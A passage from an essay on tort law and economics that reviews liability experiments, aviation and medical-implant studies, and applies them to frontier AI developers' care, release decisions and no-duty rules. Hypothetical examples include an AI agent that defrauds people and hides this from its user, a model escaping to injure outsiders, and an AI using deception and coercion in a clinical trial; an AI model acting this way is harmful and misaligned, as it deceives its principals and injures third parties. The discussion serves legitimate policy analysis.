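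One plausible reason is that people have a standard to aim for under negligence, while under strict liability they must work out for themselves how much care to take. That would weaken the usual argument for strict liability, which relies on injurers using their own knowledge well. But in the 1990 experiment, the injurer paid a sum after an accident and no other subject lost anything. The experiment also had no group without liability, so it can't show how a no-duty rule would affect care. Neither experiment let subjects choose how often to take the risk.

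Care also depends on things other than money. In *Are Individual Care Investments Affected by Past Accident Experiences*, Guerra and Parisi (2024) ran an experiment with 200 students in Valencia, half of whom made the decisions. Each decision-maker played ten periods as an injurer liable for all the harm and ten as a victim who bore their own losses, with the same money at stake. Injurers who had already played the victim spent more on care than those who hadn't, although the model predicts no difference between the two groups.

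### Leaving part of the harm unpaid

In half of the Jena sessions, the victim could lose 50 tokens instead of 30. The injurer had fewer than 50 tokens, so at least a fifth of the loss would go unpaid under any rule. In the model, this has the same effect as a no-duty rule that excludes that share of the harm.

The students took the precaution about as often when part of the loss would go unpaid as when the injurer could cover all of it. The rates were 64% and 68% of rounds, respectively, under strict liability, and 72% and 69% under negligence. Neither difference was statistically significant.

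This fits the model's prediction about shared precautions. The injurer could still lose at least 35 tokens, so under strict liability the precaution saved at least 1.4 tokens in expected damages. The precaution would have stopped being worthwhile for the injurer only if the exclusion covered more than half of the victim's loss under strict liability, or more than 60% under negligence. The negligence threshold is higher because a careless student also paid for the one accident in five that the precaution would not have prevented. The experiment did not test exclusions that large, so it is evidence that a modest exclusion can be harmless, but not that a large one can.

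The comparison is also weak because the unpaid loss fell on the same victim who received the compensation, whereas a no-duty rule splits people into those who are paid in full and those who get nothing. Students might feel better or worse about that split. Guerra and Parisi suggest a closer test for future experiments. Their design assumes that every victim receives compensation, but in practice the cost of going to court would stop some victims from suing, and they expect that injurers would then take less care.

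Another option for excluded victims is to make the injurer pay the state. In Shavell's model, this gives the injurer the same incentives as paying the victims. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2024) reports experiments that tested this, with an accident costing the injurer the same amount either way. When the fine went to a good cause, people took less care than when they faced damages. Perhaps some felt that the money would do some good even if there was an accident. A tax or fine equal to the shops' losses might therefore do less for safety than letting the shops sue.

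### Experiments that come close to activity

Angelova and colleagues suggest a further experiment to test Shavell's prediction that people do too much of an activity under negligence. In this experiment, a firm's scale would affect how much harm an accident does.

*Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019) comes closer to studying the choice of activity. Participants chose between actions that benefited themselves but could impose losses on strangers. The experiment compared no law, strict liability and negligence, and varied whether enforcement was perfect or too weak to make harmful actions unprofitable.

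Deciding whether to do something at all looks more like a choice about activity than about care, but participants in the negligence group owed damages only if the action did more harm than good. Applying that rule means judging the activity itself, which real courts seldom do. With perfect enforcement, the rule gives a selfish person the same reason to avoid harmful actions as strict liability does. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people make too many trips under ordinary negligence law, where courts consider only how carefully someone drove the van.

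Deffains and colleagues found that people weighed their own gain, after any damages, against others' uncompensated losses. Introducing a liability rule made people give those losses more weight, even when enforcement was too weak to deter anyone. There was some evidence that strict liability had a larger effect than negligence.

This suggests that a no-duty rule could have two opposite effects. Excluded victims go uncompensated, so a decent person has more reason to worry about their losses than about losses a court will compensate. But the absence of a legal obligation could also make people care less about others in general. The experiment compared a liability rule with no law at all, and a court ruling that some victims are owed no duty may have a different effect from either.

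Eisenberg and Engel (2016) point out in *Unpacking Negligence Liability* that a court ruling sets a standard, blames the defendant for falling short and orders payment, all at once. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, describes an experiment that introduced sanctions only in its final stage. Announcing the socially desirable level of a risky activity was enough on its own to reduce the activity significantly. The reviewer thought the finding important but puzzling, because jurors in a real negligence case decide only whether someone took reasonable care.

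### When aircraft owners lost the right to sue

Field studies involve real money and danger, but they are limited to the changes legislatures make. In the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, the US Congress ended manufacturers' liability to people aboard small aircraft more than 18 years old, though people on the ground could still sue. Victims could previously sue over a plane of any age, and the average small plane in service was over 24 years old.

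Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the Act to study how potential victims behave when they lose the right to sue. This is usually hard to measure, because the maker changes its behaviour at the same time as its customers. But the maker could not redesign a plane built in 1970, so when the Act barred claims over that plane, only its owner and pilot could react.

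They followed a random sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. A crude comparison between older and younger planes suggested that the Act had cut the probability of an accident by 38%. Adjusting for the model, the year of manufacture and the way risk changes with age lowered the estimate to about 11%. The base rate was roughly seven accidents a year per thousand aircraft.

Helland and Tabarrok checked this using only the years after the Act, when each plane lost cover as it turned 18, and found almost the same fall, 11.6%. When they pretended that Congress had passed the Act in 1987, they found no fall. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a fall of about 15%, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The overall reduction in the published version of the study is 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law,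 and Moral Hazard*.

So removing liability made accidents less common, as the model predicts when victims can protect themselves. This is consistent with the Jena experiment, where only the injurer could reduce the risk.

What the pilots did differently is less clear. Helland and Tabarrok had survey data on flying for only two years after the Act, and only by model of plane, not for individual planes. Total hours flown fell in every version of their analysis, but the fall was statistically significant only in the simplest, which they discount. The proportion of planes still in use fell by about 5%. Flying at night, which is more dangerous, fell by 67%, although it had made up only about 13% of hours to begin with.

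Precautions were harder to measure because the records cover only planes that crashed. If careful pilots rarely crash, these records will make pilots in general look careless. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots more evenly. In this group, the likelihood that a plane had been inspected in the previous year rose by 14.5%, compared with 5.5% in all accidents. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Overall, the share of possible precautions they took rose by about 10% in the weather group but only about 1% in all accidents.

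These results suggest that both care and activity changed, but don't show how much each contributed to the fall in accidents. Only minor accidents became less common, with no sign of a drop in those that badly damaged or destroyed the plane. Minor accidents were 12% of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to account for the whole effect. Helland and Tabarrok think a drop that large is implausible and give the result little weight.

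If it is roughly right, though, the estimate that the Act would prevent 58 deaths a year looks doubtful, because that estimate assumes fatal accidents fell in proportion. Reporting could also explain some of the pattern, since an owner who can't sue the maker has less reason to report a bent propeller. The effect would also be smaller for insured owners than for uninsured ones, because an owner whose policy covers a crash has less to lose when the right to sue disappears.

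The study can't show whether the Act made manufacturers less careful. Manufacturers remain liable for a new plane's first 18 years, so designing a stronger wing still saves them money. The same wing also protects people who fly in the plane later and can't sue. In the model's terms, this is a shared precaution with some victims excluded. Liability for a plane built after the Act could not end until 2012, nearly a decade after the data end.

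The people who lost their claims were also informed customers rather than strangers, and excluding informed customers does little damage in the model. Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the Act, apparently because they cared more about being able to buy new planes than about suing over old ones.

### Products that leave the market

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the small-aircraft industry's liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and estimate that this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. People kept flying old planes instead, and some bought homebuilt ones, which crash more often. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

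In Shavell's model, a higher price cuts demand for a dangerous product and so reduces harm. Here, liability raised the price of the safer new planes, but people could keep flying the old ones they already owned. If the delivery firm's customers responded to higher fares by collecting their parcels in worn-out cars, six careful trips would no longer be the best outcome. The main doubt is whether liability caused most of the fall in sales, since there was a deep recession in the early 1980s and owners already had thousands of serviceable planes to choose from.

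After the Act, Cessna and Beech started making small planes again, and Piper returned from bankruptcy. But it isn't obvious why the Act would have revived production. Most of the liability it removed was for planes already sold, which the makers faced whether or not they built new ones. For a new plane, it removed only claims that would arise at least 18 years later. Perhaps old claims had left the makers short of money to restart production, or perhaps the strong economy of the late 1990s would have revived sales anyway.

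Medical implants provide a cleaner test of the effect on supply. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold polymers and silicone to implant makers and left them to test whether the finished products were safe. Then a series of problems emerged with jaw implants. The leading maker, Vitek, filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and patients with its implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the material and could still pay damages. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Suppliers began to withdraw from the implant business altogether.

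Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, used US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 to compare implants with other devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants because patients and doctors might have lost confidence in those products. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The trends had not differed in this way before 1990, and the decline grew as more suppliers withdrew.

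Implant makers might also have become afraid of being sued themselves. To check this, Galasso and Luo compared US firms with foreign ones, which faced similar legal risks in the American market but could more easily buy materials abroad. US firms' patenting fell significantly relative to foreign firms'. Some of that gap could be due to foreign firms moving into areas that US firms had left, which would make the total loss of invention smaller than it looks. The Food and Drug Administration also approved fewer new devices.

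Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall. In Galasso and Luo's model, a supplier with many other customers loses little by giving up a small, risky market. The implant makers had few alternatives and bore most of the consequences.

This is a change in activity, since the suppliers decided whether to sell at all. The study doesn't measure care. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't subtract the cost of the injuries those implants would have caused, so the estimate can't show whether the withdrawal made society worse off overall.

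In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers from liability as long as they did not help to design or make the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually relative to patenting of other devices, starting four or five years later. Galasso and Luo call their analysis of this recovery illustrative. Other changes in medicine or the economy could explain a recovery that began so long after the Act.

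The 1998 Act is the closest example in these studies to a no-duty rule. Patients could no longer sue the supplier but could still sue the implant maker. The exemption would do little harm to care if the supplier had little control over safety and the maker could pay damages. But the patients had turned to DuPont, the supplier, because Vitek, the maker, could not pay.

### Fewer launches, but not always fewer inventions

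Galasso and Luo cite two earlier large studies in which liability encouraged new technology on average, so the implant study doesn't show that liability generally holds it back. In 1993, Viscusi and Moore found that large US companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more of their income on research. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. Doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that prevent injuries, which gives companies a reason to invent them.

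The correlation found by Viscusi and Moore is fairly weak evidence, since companies that do a lot of research may make riskier products. The comparison between states is stronger evidence, though states that pass one legal reform often pass others around the same time. These results are compatible with the implant study. Liability can encourage research when a company can respond by making its product safer. DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, so it stopped selling the material.

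More recently, Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied how lawsuits against leading medical device companies affected product launches and patenting, a measure of invention. After a lawsuit, the defendant and other companies selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products. The effect did not spread to other types of device, and the companies' patenting did not slow down.

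A fall in launches could mean less activity or more care. Some companies may have dropped a product, while others may have tested it for longer before selling it. A count of launches does not distinguish these responses, even though dropping a product saves patients from a device they never needed, while longer testing gives them a better one later.

### How far this applies to AI

Helland and Tabarrok warn against generalising from aircraft, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have a lot of information about safety. Generalising to AI is even harder when a system hurts people who never used it. A pilot who can't sue can stop flying at night, but someone whom a chatbot user attacks, or a company whose systems an AI agent breaks into, has far fewer options. Extra precautions by these victims are unlikely to make up for any loss of care by the developer.

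Developers can also retrain a model, add a filter or withdraw a feature after release, whereas a plane's design is fixed when it leaves the factory. That fixed design made it easy to isolate pilots' behaviour when studying the 1994 Act. If a no-duty rule reduced a developer's liability, the developer could cut back on safety work for a model already in use. The fall in accidents among old planes therefore gives no reason to expect a similar fall for AI.

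The implant study is a closer match for AI developers that supply other firms. Galasso and Luo suggest that their mechanism could apply to AI because large companies supply general-purpose inputs to many small ones. For example, a developer that earns most of its money from office software might refuse to supply a start-up building a medical chatbot if the start-up's patients could sue the developer for all their losses. Galasso and Luo think such refusals are most likely when harm is hard to predict and the small firms would go bankrupt if sued.

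But a frontier developer has far more control over what its model tells a patient than DuPont had over a jaw implant. The 1998 exemption did not protect suppliers that helped with design, and a developer that runs its own chatbot is in the position of the implant maker. An exemption modelled on the Act might suit a company that sells chips or storage to AI developers, but it would be much harder to justify for the company that trained the model.

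The software market also makes it hard for one state to experiment with liability rules. Galasso and Luo describe an argument by Helland and colleagues that applies when a product's maker must charge the same price everywhere. If a small state moves liability from doctors to drug companies, the companies can't raise the price just for that state. Doctors there face less liability for prescribing the drug, so sales of a potentially harmful product can rise. If a state moved liability from the businesses that use an AI model to its developer, those businesses could likewise use the model more, unless the developer restricted access in that state.

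Statistical studies of AI liability will probably be less precise than those on aircraft and implants. Helland and Tabarrok had data on thousands of accidents, and could compare planes of the same model that differed only in whether they were more than 18 years old. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a single faulty update can reach all of a model's users at once. Researchers may be able to measure how liability affects common harms, such as bad medical advice. Rare disasters would provide too few cases to compare, and the most serious ones may never have happened before.

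## Whether releasing a frontier model is a question of care or of activity

A developer that spends two more months testing a model before release takes more care. It also supplies the model for two months less, which looks like a cut in activity. Under negligence, courts mostly judge care. If they class the decision to release a model as activity, a developer that follows the usual precautions can release the model whenever it likes and leave other people to bear the remaining harm.

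Two legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects courts to leave decisions to release a model alone, and concludes that AI developers should face strict liability. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation), argues that negligence law is broad and flexible enough to cover careless releases.

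### What courts are willing to examine

Hand's test doesn't define which decisions count as precautions. Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that a court could in principle treat not taking a car trip as a precaution, and ask whether the burden on the driver of staying at home would have been less than the harm it prevented.

This would lead the delivery firm to make the right number of trips. Skipping the tenth careful trip would cost the firm 0.5, which is the gain of 2.5 minus the 2 it spends on care, and would prevent harm of 4, so making that trip is negligent under Hand's test. Skipping the sixth would cost the firm 4.5, which is more than the harm of 4 it would prevent, so the firm may make that trip. The firm would stop at six trips, as it does under strict liability.

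Courts don't do this, for the reasons Shavell gave in 1980. Weil quotes Richard Posner, who didn't expect courts to compare whole industries either. Taken literally, Hand's test would require a court to ask whether goods should have gone by canal instead of by rail. Posner thought it better to make the railways liable, so that traffic would move to the canals if the canals were better.

So the line between care and activity depends largely on what courts can find out, and it can move as that changes. A developer's records may show how many AI agents it ran on a given day far more exactly than anyone can show how far a motorist drove last year. That would remove one of Shavell's reasons for leaving activity out of the standard of care, but it wouldn't help a judge decide how many agents the developer should have run.

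Weil also describes a choice that fits neither category well, which he calls the mode of activity. Someone who has decided to take a trip, and to drive carefully, still chooses between a small car and a large SUV that is more likely to kill a pedestrian. Courts rarely weigh the SUV's private benefits against the extra danger to other people.

Whether courts treat the mode of an activity as part of care can make a large difference. Suppose the delivery firm could switch to lighter vans, which would cost it 1 more a trip and reduce the harm that remains after due care from 4 to 2. Under strict liability, it would switch and make seven trips, for a net social gain of 24.5. Under negligence, if courts ignored the choice of van, the firm would keep the heavy ones and society would gain only 10. If courts treated the choice of van as care, the firm would switch and make nine trips, and society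 would gain 22.5. Most of strict liability's advantage in this example therefore comes from courts ignoring the choice of van, which they could have examined.

The amount of activity can also affect how much care is due. Under Hand's test, a developer doesn't have to run a $10 million safety evaluation that prevents $1 of harm per user if its model has five million users, but does if it has fifty million. This gives the developer a reason to keep a release small. Weil quotes an example from David Gilo and Ehud Guttel in which a factory could prevent all its pollution with a taller chimney costing $120. At low output the factory earns $1,000 and causes $110 of harm, so it doesn't have to build the chimney. At high output it would earn $1,100 and cause $130 of harm, so it would have to build the chimney and would keep only $980. The factory therefore stays small, although society would be $90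 better off with high output and the chimney.

### A developer's decisions

Each main decision about a frontier model has a part that looks like care and a part that looks like activity. A court could plausibly divide them like this:

| Decision | Questions a court could treat as care | Questions it would probably leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Did the developer look for dangerous capabilities and protect the model from theft? | Should anyone have trained such a capable model? |
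| Internal use | Did the developer monitor its agents and limit what they could reach? | How much of its research should it have handed to them? |
| Staged access | Who got the model first, and what checks did they have to pass? | How many customers should it have admitted each month? |
| Open weights | What tests and safeguards came before publication? | Was publication worth its effects on research, competition and national security? |
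| Users and agents | Did monitoring keep up with use? | How many should there have been? |
| Release date | Did the developer finish the tests it should have done? | Would society have been better off waiting another year? |

Release can't be the only decision that matters, because developers also use their best models internally, mainly to speed up their own research. A model that escapes can injure outsiders before anyone has bought it. Ramakrishnan argues that product liability, which normally depends on a commercial sale, would not cover many such injuries but negligence would. Negligence would also cover a developer that carelessly let somebody steal its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

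Staged access is closer to care than the table may suggest, because the delay itself can reduce risk. If operators of critical infrastructure get a model before the public, they can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic released a powerful recent model this way. Developers can also restrict what a model does for particular people or on particular topics. OpenAI lets users verify their identity to do potentially high-risk cybersecurity work, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a less capable model. A court can ask whether a developer should have used one of these measures without deciding how many people should have access to AI.

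Publishing a model's weights is the hardest decision to classify as a question of care or of activity. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, so publication looks like a failure of care if the model is dangerous. But it also lets outside researchers study the model's safety, and it may reduce the power of the largest companies. It could strengthen a hostile government, or draw other countries towards American technology instead of that government's. A judge who applied Hand's test to the whole decision would have to put a value on all these effects.

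### Harm that no known precaution would have prevented

Weil bases his prediction on ordinary road accidents. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to ask only whether AI developers used well-established safety practices. In Noema magazine, he writes that courts are unlikely to consider whether it is reasonable to train and deploy advanced AI at all.

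Weil's example is a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and hides this from the user. The victims can't blame the user, who had no way of knowing. Under Rhode Island law, they would have to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have prevented the fraud, which Weil says may not be possible.

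Victims may be unable to show that the developer omitted a suitable precaution, for either of two reasons. Perhaps one existed, but the victims can't find out what it was or prove that it would have worked. Or perhaps nobody yet knew how to prevent this kind of behaviour. Better access to evidence would help only in the first case, because in the second there was no precaution to omit.

Weil (2024) writes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that nobody yet knows how to build AI systems that would stay reliably safe however capable they became. Strict liability would give developers a reason to find out how. If the delivery firm could spend 10 a day on research that cut the harm remaining after due care from 4 a trip to 1, its daily profit under strict liability would rise from 18 to 30.5, net of the research spending. Under negligence, the firm would spend the 10 and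 save nothing, because a firm that takes due care doesn't pay for the remaining harm.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that stops short of strict liability for everything a model does. Victims would have to show that the AI system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable even if it had taken every known precaution. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, goes further and declares training and releasing a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity.

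### When the release itself is careless

Delaying a model's release is a known precaution that developers can nearly always take. If courts treat delay as an option the developer should have considered, the gap in negligence that worries Weil shrinks.

Ramakrishnan says negligence can cover what lawyers call negligent entrustment. Lending a car to an obviously drunk friend is careless even if the car is in perfect order. Similarly, a developer could be negligent for giving a dangerous model to the wrong people even if the model worked exactly as intended. The claim concerns the decision to hand over the model, so a court that hears it is already judging at least one kind of release.

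The earlier cases suggest that judges can decide whether something should be done at all when the answer is a plain yes or no. The Pennsylvania court was willing to ask whether a drug was too dangerous for anyone to take, and a court could ask the same about a model. Weil's prediction therefore looks too strong for the worst releases. It is more convincing for a model that does a great deal of both good and harm, where the best answer might be to release it to half as many people or six months later.

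Custom may also bring release decisions into the standard of care. Weil accepts that courts sometimes judge a person's choice of mode because a statute or industry custom discourages it. In a 2024 article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors wrote that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers gave powerful hacking tools to infrastructure operators first, a developer that gave them to everyone at once would have to justify that choice. But custom can also protect careless firms, because a hurried release may look normal if every developer cuts its testing short to keep up with the others.

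### Pleading a release date as a lack of care

A claimant can most easily challenge a release date by arguing that the developer skipped tests, which turns a complaint about speed into a question of care. Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of safety tests, learns that a rival is about to launch, and releases its model after only two weeks. A jury could find that the developer should have finished its own tests without deciding how quickly AI should advance.

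The claimant would still have to prove causation. If the missing six weeks of tests would probably have revealed the fault that injured her, and the developer would then have fixed it, she can win. If there was only a 40% chance that the tests would have revealed it, she normally loses, even though skipping them was plainly careless. Such claims are therefore more likely to succeed for faults that standard tests are good at finding, and unlikely to succeed for new kinds of behaviour that nobody was testing for, which are Weil's concern.

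A court also can't tell from a finished set of tests whether the developer should have waited longer. Two developers might both complete the standard eight weeks of testing, one for a recipe chatbot and the other for a system that can hack into banks. Hand's test would require more of the second developer, but a claimant would have to say what else the developer should have done and how that would have helped.

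Testing creates a further problem because claimants can use the results as evidence against a developer that finds a danger and releases the model anyway. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. A court can reply that a careful developer would have looked, but this is easier to say about familiar risks than about risks that only the developer was in a position to discover. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is not enough and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check that developers investigate and reduce these risks.

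If a chatbot behaves in an obviously bad way, such as by encouraging a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let a jury find the developer negligent from that behaviour alone, without expert evidence about what the developer did wrong. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, alleges similar facts. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger rule, under which the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

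He thinks most such claimants would reach a jury anyway, and cites the Florida ruling against Character.AI as some initial evidence, though that case never went to trial. The main benefit of his proposal would be cheaper and more certain claims, which should raise the settlements developers expect to pay.

The proposal helps when a precaution existed but the claimant couldn't identify it. A developer that took reasonable care could still defend itself, so in theory negligence would still exclude harm that nobody knew how to prevent. In practice, juries might sometimes find careful developers liable, which would make the rule a little more like strict liability. If the delivery firm took due care but still had to pay for half of the remaining harm, each trip would cost it 4 and it would make eight trips. Society would gain 16, compared with 10 under accurate negligence and 18 under strict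 liability. These mistakes help in the example because they make the firm pay for some of the harm it would otherwise ignore. They wouldn't help if juries also misjudged how much care was due, since Weil argues that even small errors in applying Hand's test can badly distort how much care people take.

### Harm that falls outside the duty of care

None of this helps a claimant to whom the developer owes no duty. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of a company's AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer, and a chatbot that talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe emotional distress. Even if the developer was careless in both cases, he says, the victims can't recover under existing negligence law, because it imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

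A human sales agent who committed the fraud would be personally liable for it, but nobody can sue a model. The no-duty rule for financial loss therefore leaves more victims without a claim when the agent is a model. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care so that developers must take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

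Like the Rhode Island bill, Ramakrishnan's proposal makes liability depend on how the law would treat a human who behaved as the AI system did. But a developer that took reasonable care would win under the proposal and lose under the bill. Both would give fraud victims a claim they may not have now, and in the delivery model, letting more victims sue never makes the firm less careful.

Neither negligence nor strict liability would much help a business that loses trade because an AI agent accidentally shuts down a payment network. The usual rule against claims for purely financial loss would probably bar the claim even if a human employee had made the same mistake.

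### Useful capabilities and who should pay for them

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it does not account for benefits to outsiders. He fears that developers would respond by withholding useful capabilities, including tools people could use to defend themselves. Under a negligence rule, a court can consider these benefits when it decides what was reasonable.

Suppose a model that finds security flaws earns its developer 3 from customers who want to protect their systems. Outsiders gain 10 because the software they use becomes safer, but criminals use the model to cause harm of 4. The net gain to society is 9. Strict liability would make the developer pay 4 to earn 3, so it would withhold the model. Under negligence, a developer that had taken due care would pay nothing, so it would release the model.

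Negligence would also let the developer release the model if outsiders gained only 0.5, and society would then lose 0.5. The argument therefore depends on how large the outside benefits are compared with the harm. Weil replies that such benefits don't necessarily justify leaving victims to bear the harm. That would make sense only if liability reduced the benefits by more than it reduced the harm, and if the government had no better way to reward those benefits. He points out that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to grants and other subsidies for AI, though he accepts that their targeting is debatable.

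A general research grant wouldn't change whether the developer releases the security model, because the developer could take the grant and still withhold the model. The government would have to pay at least 1 for the release itself. That seems practical when the beneficiaries are easy to identify, such as hospitals and power companies, but much less practical when they are everyone who uses the internet.

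Weil also answers that developers can often make a model safer without losing most of what makes it useful. Suppose the developer could offer the security tool only to customers who prove their identity. The developer would then earn 2 instead of 3, outsiders would gain 9 instead of 10, and criminals would cause harm of 1 instead of 4. Society's net gain would be 10, compared with 9 from an unrestricted release. Under strict liability the developer would choose the restricted version, because it would earn 2 and pay 1 in damages rather than earn 3 and pay 4.

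Under negligence, the developer would prefer the unrestricted version unless courts required identity checks. Courts should require them under Hand's test, because the checks cost the developer and outsiders 2 in total and prevent harm of 3. So negligence produces the same result only if courts treat access as a matter of care, rather than as part of the decision to do business at all.

Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence therefore depends on courts giving outside benefits the right weight. They have to estimate these benefits, which is difficult because nobody pays a price that would show how large they are. A court comparing a tool with and without identity checks only has to estimate how much good the checks would prevent, but to decide whether a developer should have published a model's weights, it would have to estimate the value of the whole release. His argument is therefore stronger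 for particular safeguards than for the choice between releasing a model and keeping it private.

### Harm too large to pay for

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. These catastrophes are his strongest concern, but they also create the greatest difficulty for his proposal, because a developer whose assets cannot cover the harm has the same incentives as one protected by a rule that bars some of the victims from suing.

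Weil uses the example of a system with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $2 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets can expect to pay only 0.2% of those assets, or $200 million, as if the law excluded nine-tenths of the victims. If the catastrophe would cause $5 trillion of harm, the expected harm rises to $10 billion, but the developer still expects to pay $200 million, so it has no financial reason to be more careful with the more dangerous system.

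Negligence sometimes does better than strict liability here. A developer that takes due care under negligence owes nothing, so care can save it the whole $200 million. Under strict liability it would still be liable if the catastrophe happened despite its precautions, so care saves it only part of that sum. But the advantage appears only if victims can prove causation. Suppose courts would require either of two precautions, one preventing 60% of the risk and the other 40%, and claimants win in full if they show that the precaution would probably have prevented the catastrophe:

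| | Precaution that prevents 60% of the risk | Precaution that prevents 40% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented if the catastrophe costs $1 trillion | $1.2 billion | $800 million |
| Expected harm prevented if it costs $5 trillion | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| Saving to the developer under strict liability | $120 million | $80 million |
| Saving to the developer under negligence | $200 million | nothing |

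The claim that negligence gives better incentives for care when developers can't pay full damages is true for some precautions and false for others. If a month's delay cost the developer $150 million and prevented 60% of the risk, the developer would wait under negligence but not under strict liability. If the delay cost $50 million and prevented 40% of the risk, the developer would wait only under strict liability. It wouldn't spend $500 million on either delay under either rule, although each would be worth that much to society even if the catastrophe cost only $1 trillion.

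A no-duty rule does more to reduce care when a developer could pay for a large accident in full than when a disaster would bankrupt it. In such a disaster, barring half of the victims from suing doesn't reduce the total the developer pays, because the remaining victims would claim $500 billion and share the same $100 billion. Under strict liability, the rule would weaken the developer's incentives in that case only if it excluded more than nine-tenths of the harm. But if an accident caused $50 billion of harm, which the developer could pay, excluding half of the victims would halve its bill.

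Weil proposes making developers pay in advance for harm that would be too large for them to pay for afterwards, by charging them punitive damages when they cause smaller accidents that could have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and uses deception and coercion to recruit 100 people, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would total $10 million. If the jury decided that using the system had also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, for a total of $2 billion, which is the expected harm from the catastrophe.

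The award is the right size only if every such system causes a smaller accident that ends in court. If only one in ten did, the developer would pay on average $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion, and the award would have to be ten times larger to compensate. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if such warning accidents are rare. He also recognises that American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are a large multiple of the ordinary damages, such as the multiple of 200 in his example.

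He would therefore also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. This would affect the release decision directly, because an insurer that considered a model too dangerous would charge more or refuse to cover it before anyone was hurt. A court would not have to decide whether releasing the model was care or activity. But the insurer would have to estimate the chance of an event that may never have happened before, and its assets are also limited.

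Some effects of a release would fall outside all of these rules. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese developers learn enough from them to catch up with the leading American companies. OpenAI feels pressure to move faster, takes less care, and releases a system that injures people. He thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for those injuries, even though its release helped cause them.

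## Models of safety investment and release dates

Frontier AI developers differ from the delivery firm in two ways that change what a no-duty rule does. The delivery firm pays for care on every trip, whereas a developer that finds a way to stop its model helping with fraud pays for the research once, and the fix protects people in every later conversation. The developer also has to decide when to release the model, while the delivery firm's choice doesn't involve timing.

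### Safety work that a developer pays for once

Suppose a developer can spend 30 on a safeguard that, for each business using its model, cuts expected harm by 1 to covered victims and by 4 to excluded ones. Counting harm to both groups, the safeguard is worth buying if more than 6 businesses use the model. Under strict liability to covered victims only, the developer saves 1 per business, so it buys the safeguard only if more than 30 businesses use the model.

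With 20 customers, the safeguard would cost 30 and prevent harm of 100, but the developer would turn it down because it would save only 20 in damages. With 40 customers, the developer would buy it. Excluding four-fifths of the harm therefore makes the developer wait until it is five times as large as it would need to be if it were liable for all the harm. As with the delivery firm's brakes, the exclusion doesn't remove the incentive altogether.

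This is mildly reassuring about the largest developers, which can spread the fixed cost of a safeguard over a huge number of users. But their advantage shrinks if the safeguard stops working with each new model and they have to pay for another.

### Staying small to avoid a duty

Under negligence, a developer may have a reason to stay below the size at which a safeguard becomes compulsory. Weil took his example of the factory with the chimney from Gilo and Guttel's *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* (2009), which argues that scholars had focused on careful people who do too much of an activity and overlooked careless people who do too little of it.

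Suppose that each business is worth 6 to the developer, that ten businesses want the model, and that the safeguard removes all the harm. With six customers, the safeguard would cost 30 and prevent 30 of harm, so Hand's test doesn't require it. The developer earns 36 and owes nothing. With ten customers, the developer would have to buy the safeguard and would earn only 60 − 30 = 30, so it turns four customers away. Society then gains 36 − 30 = 6, although it would gain 30 if the developer bought the safeguard and served all ten.

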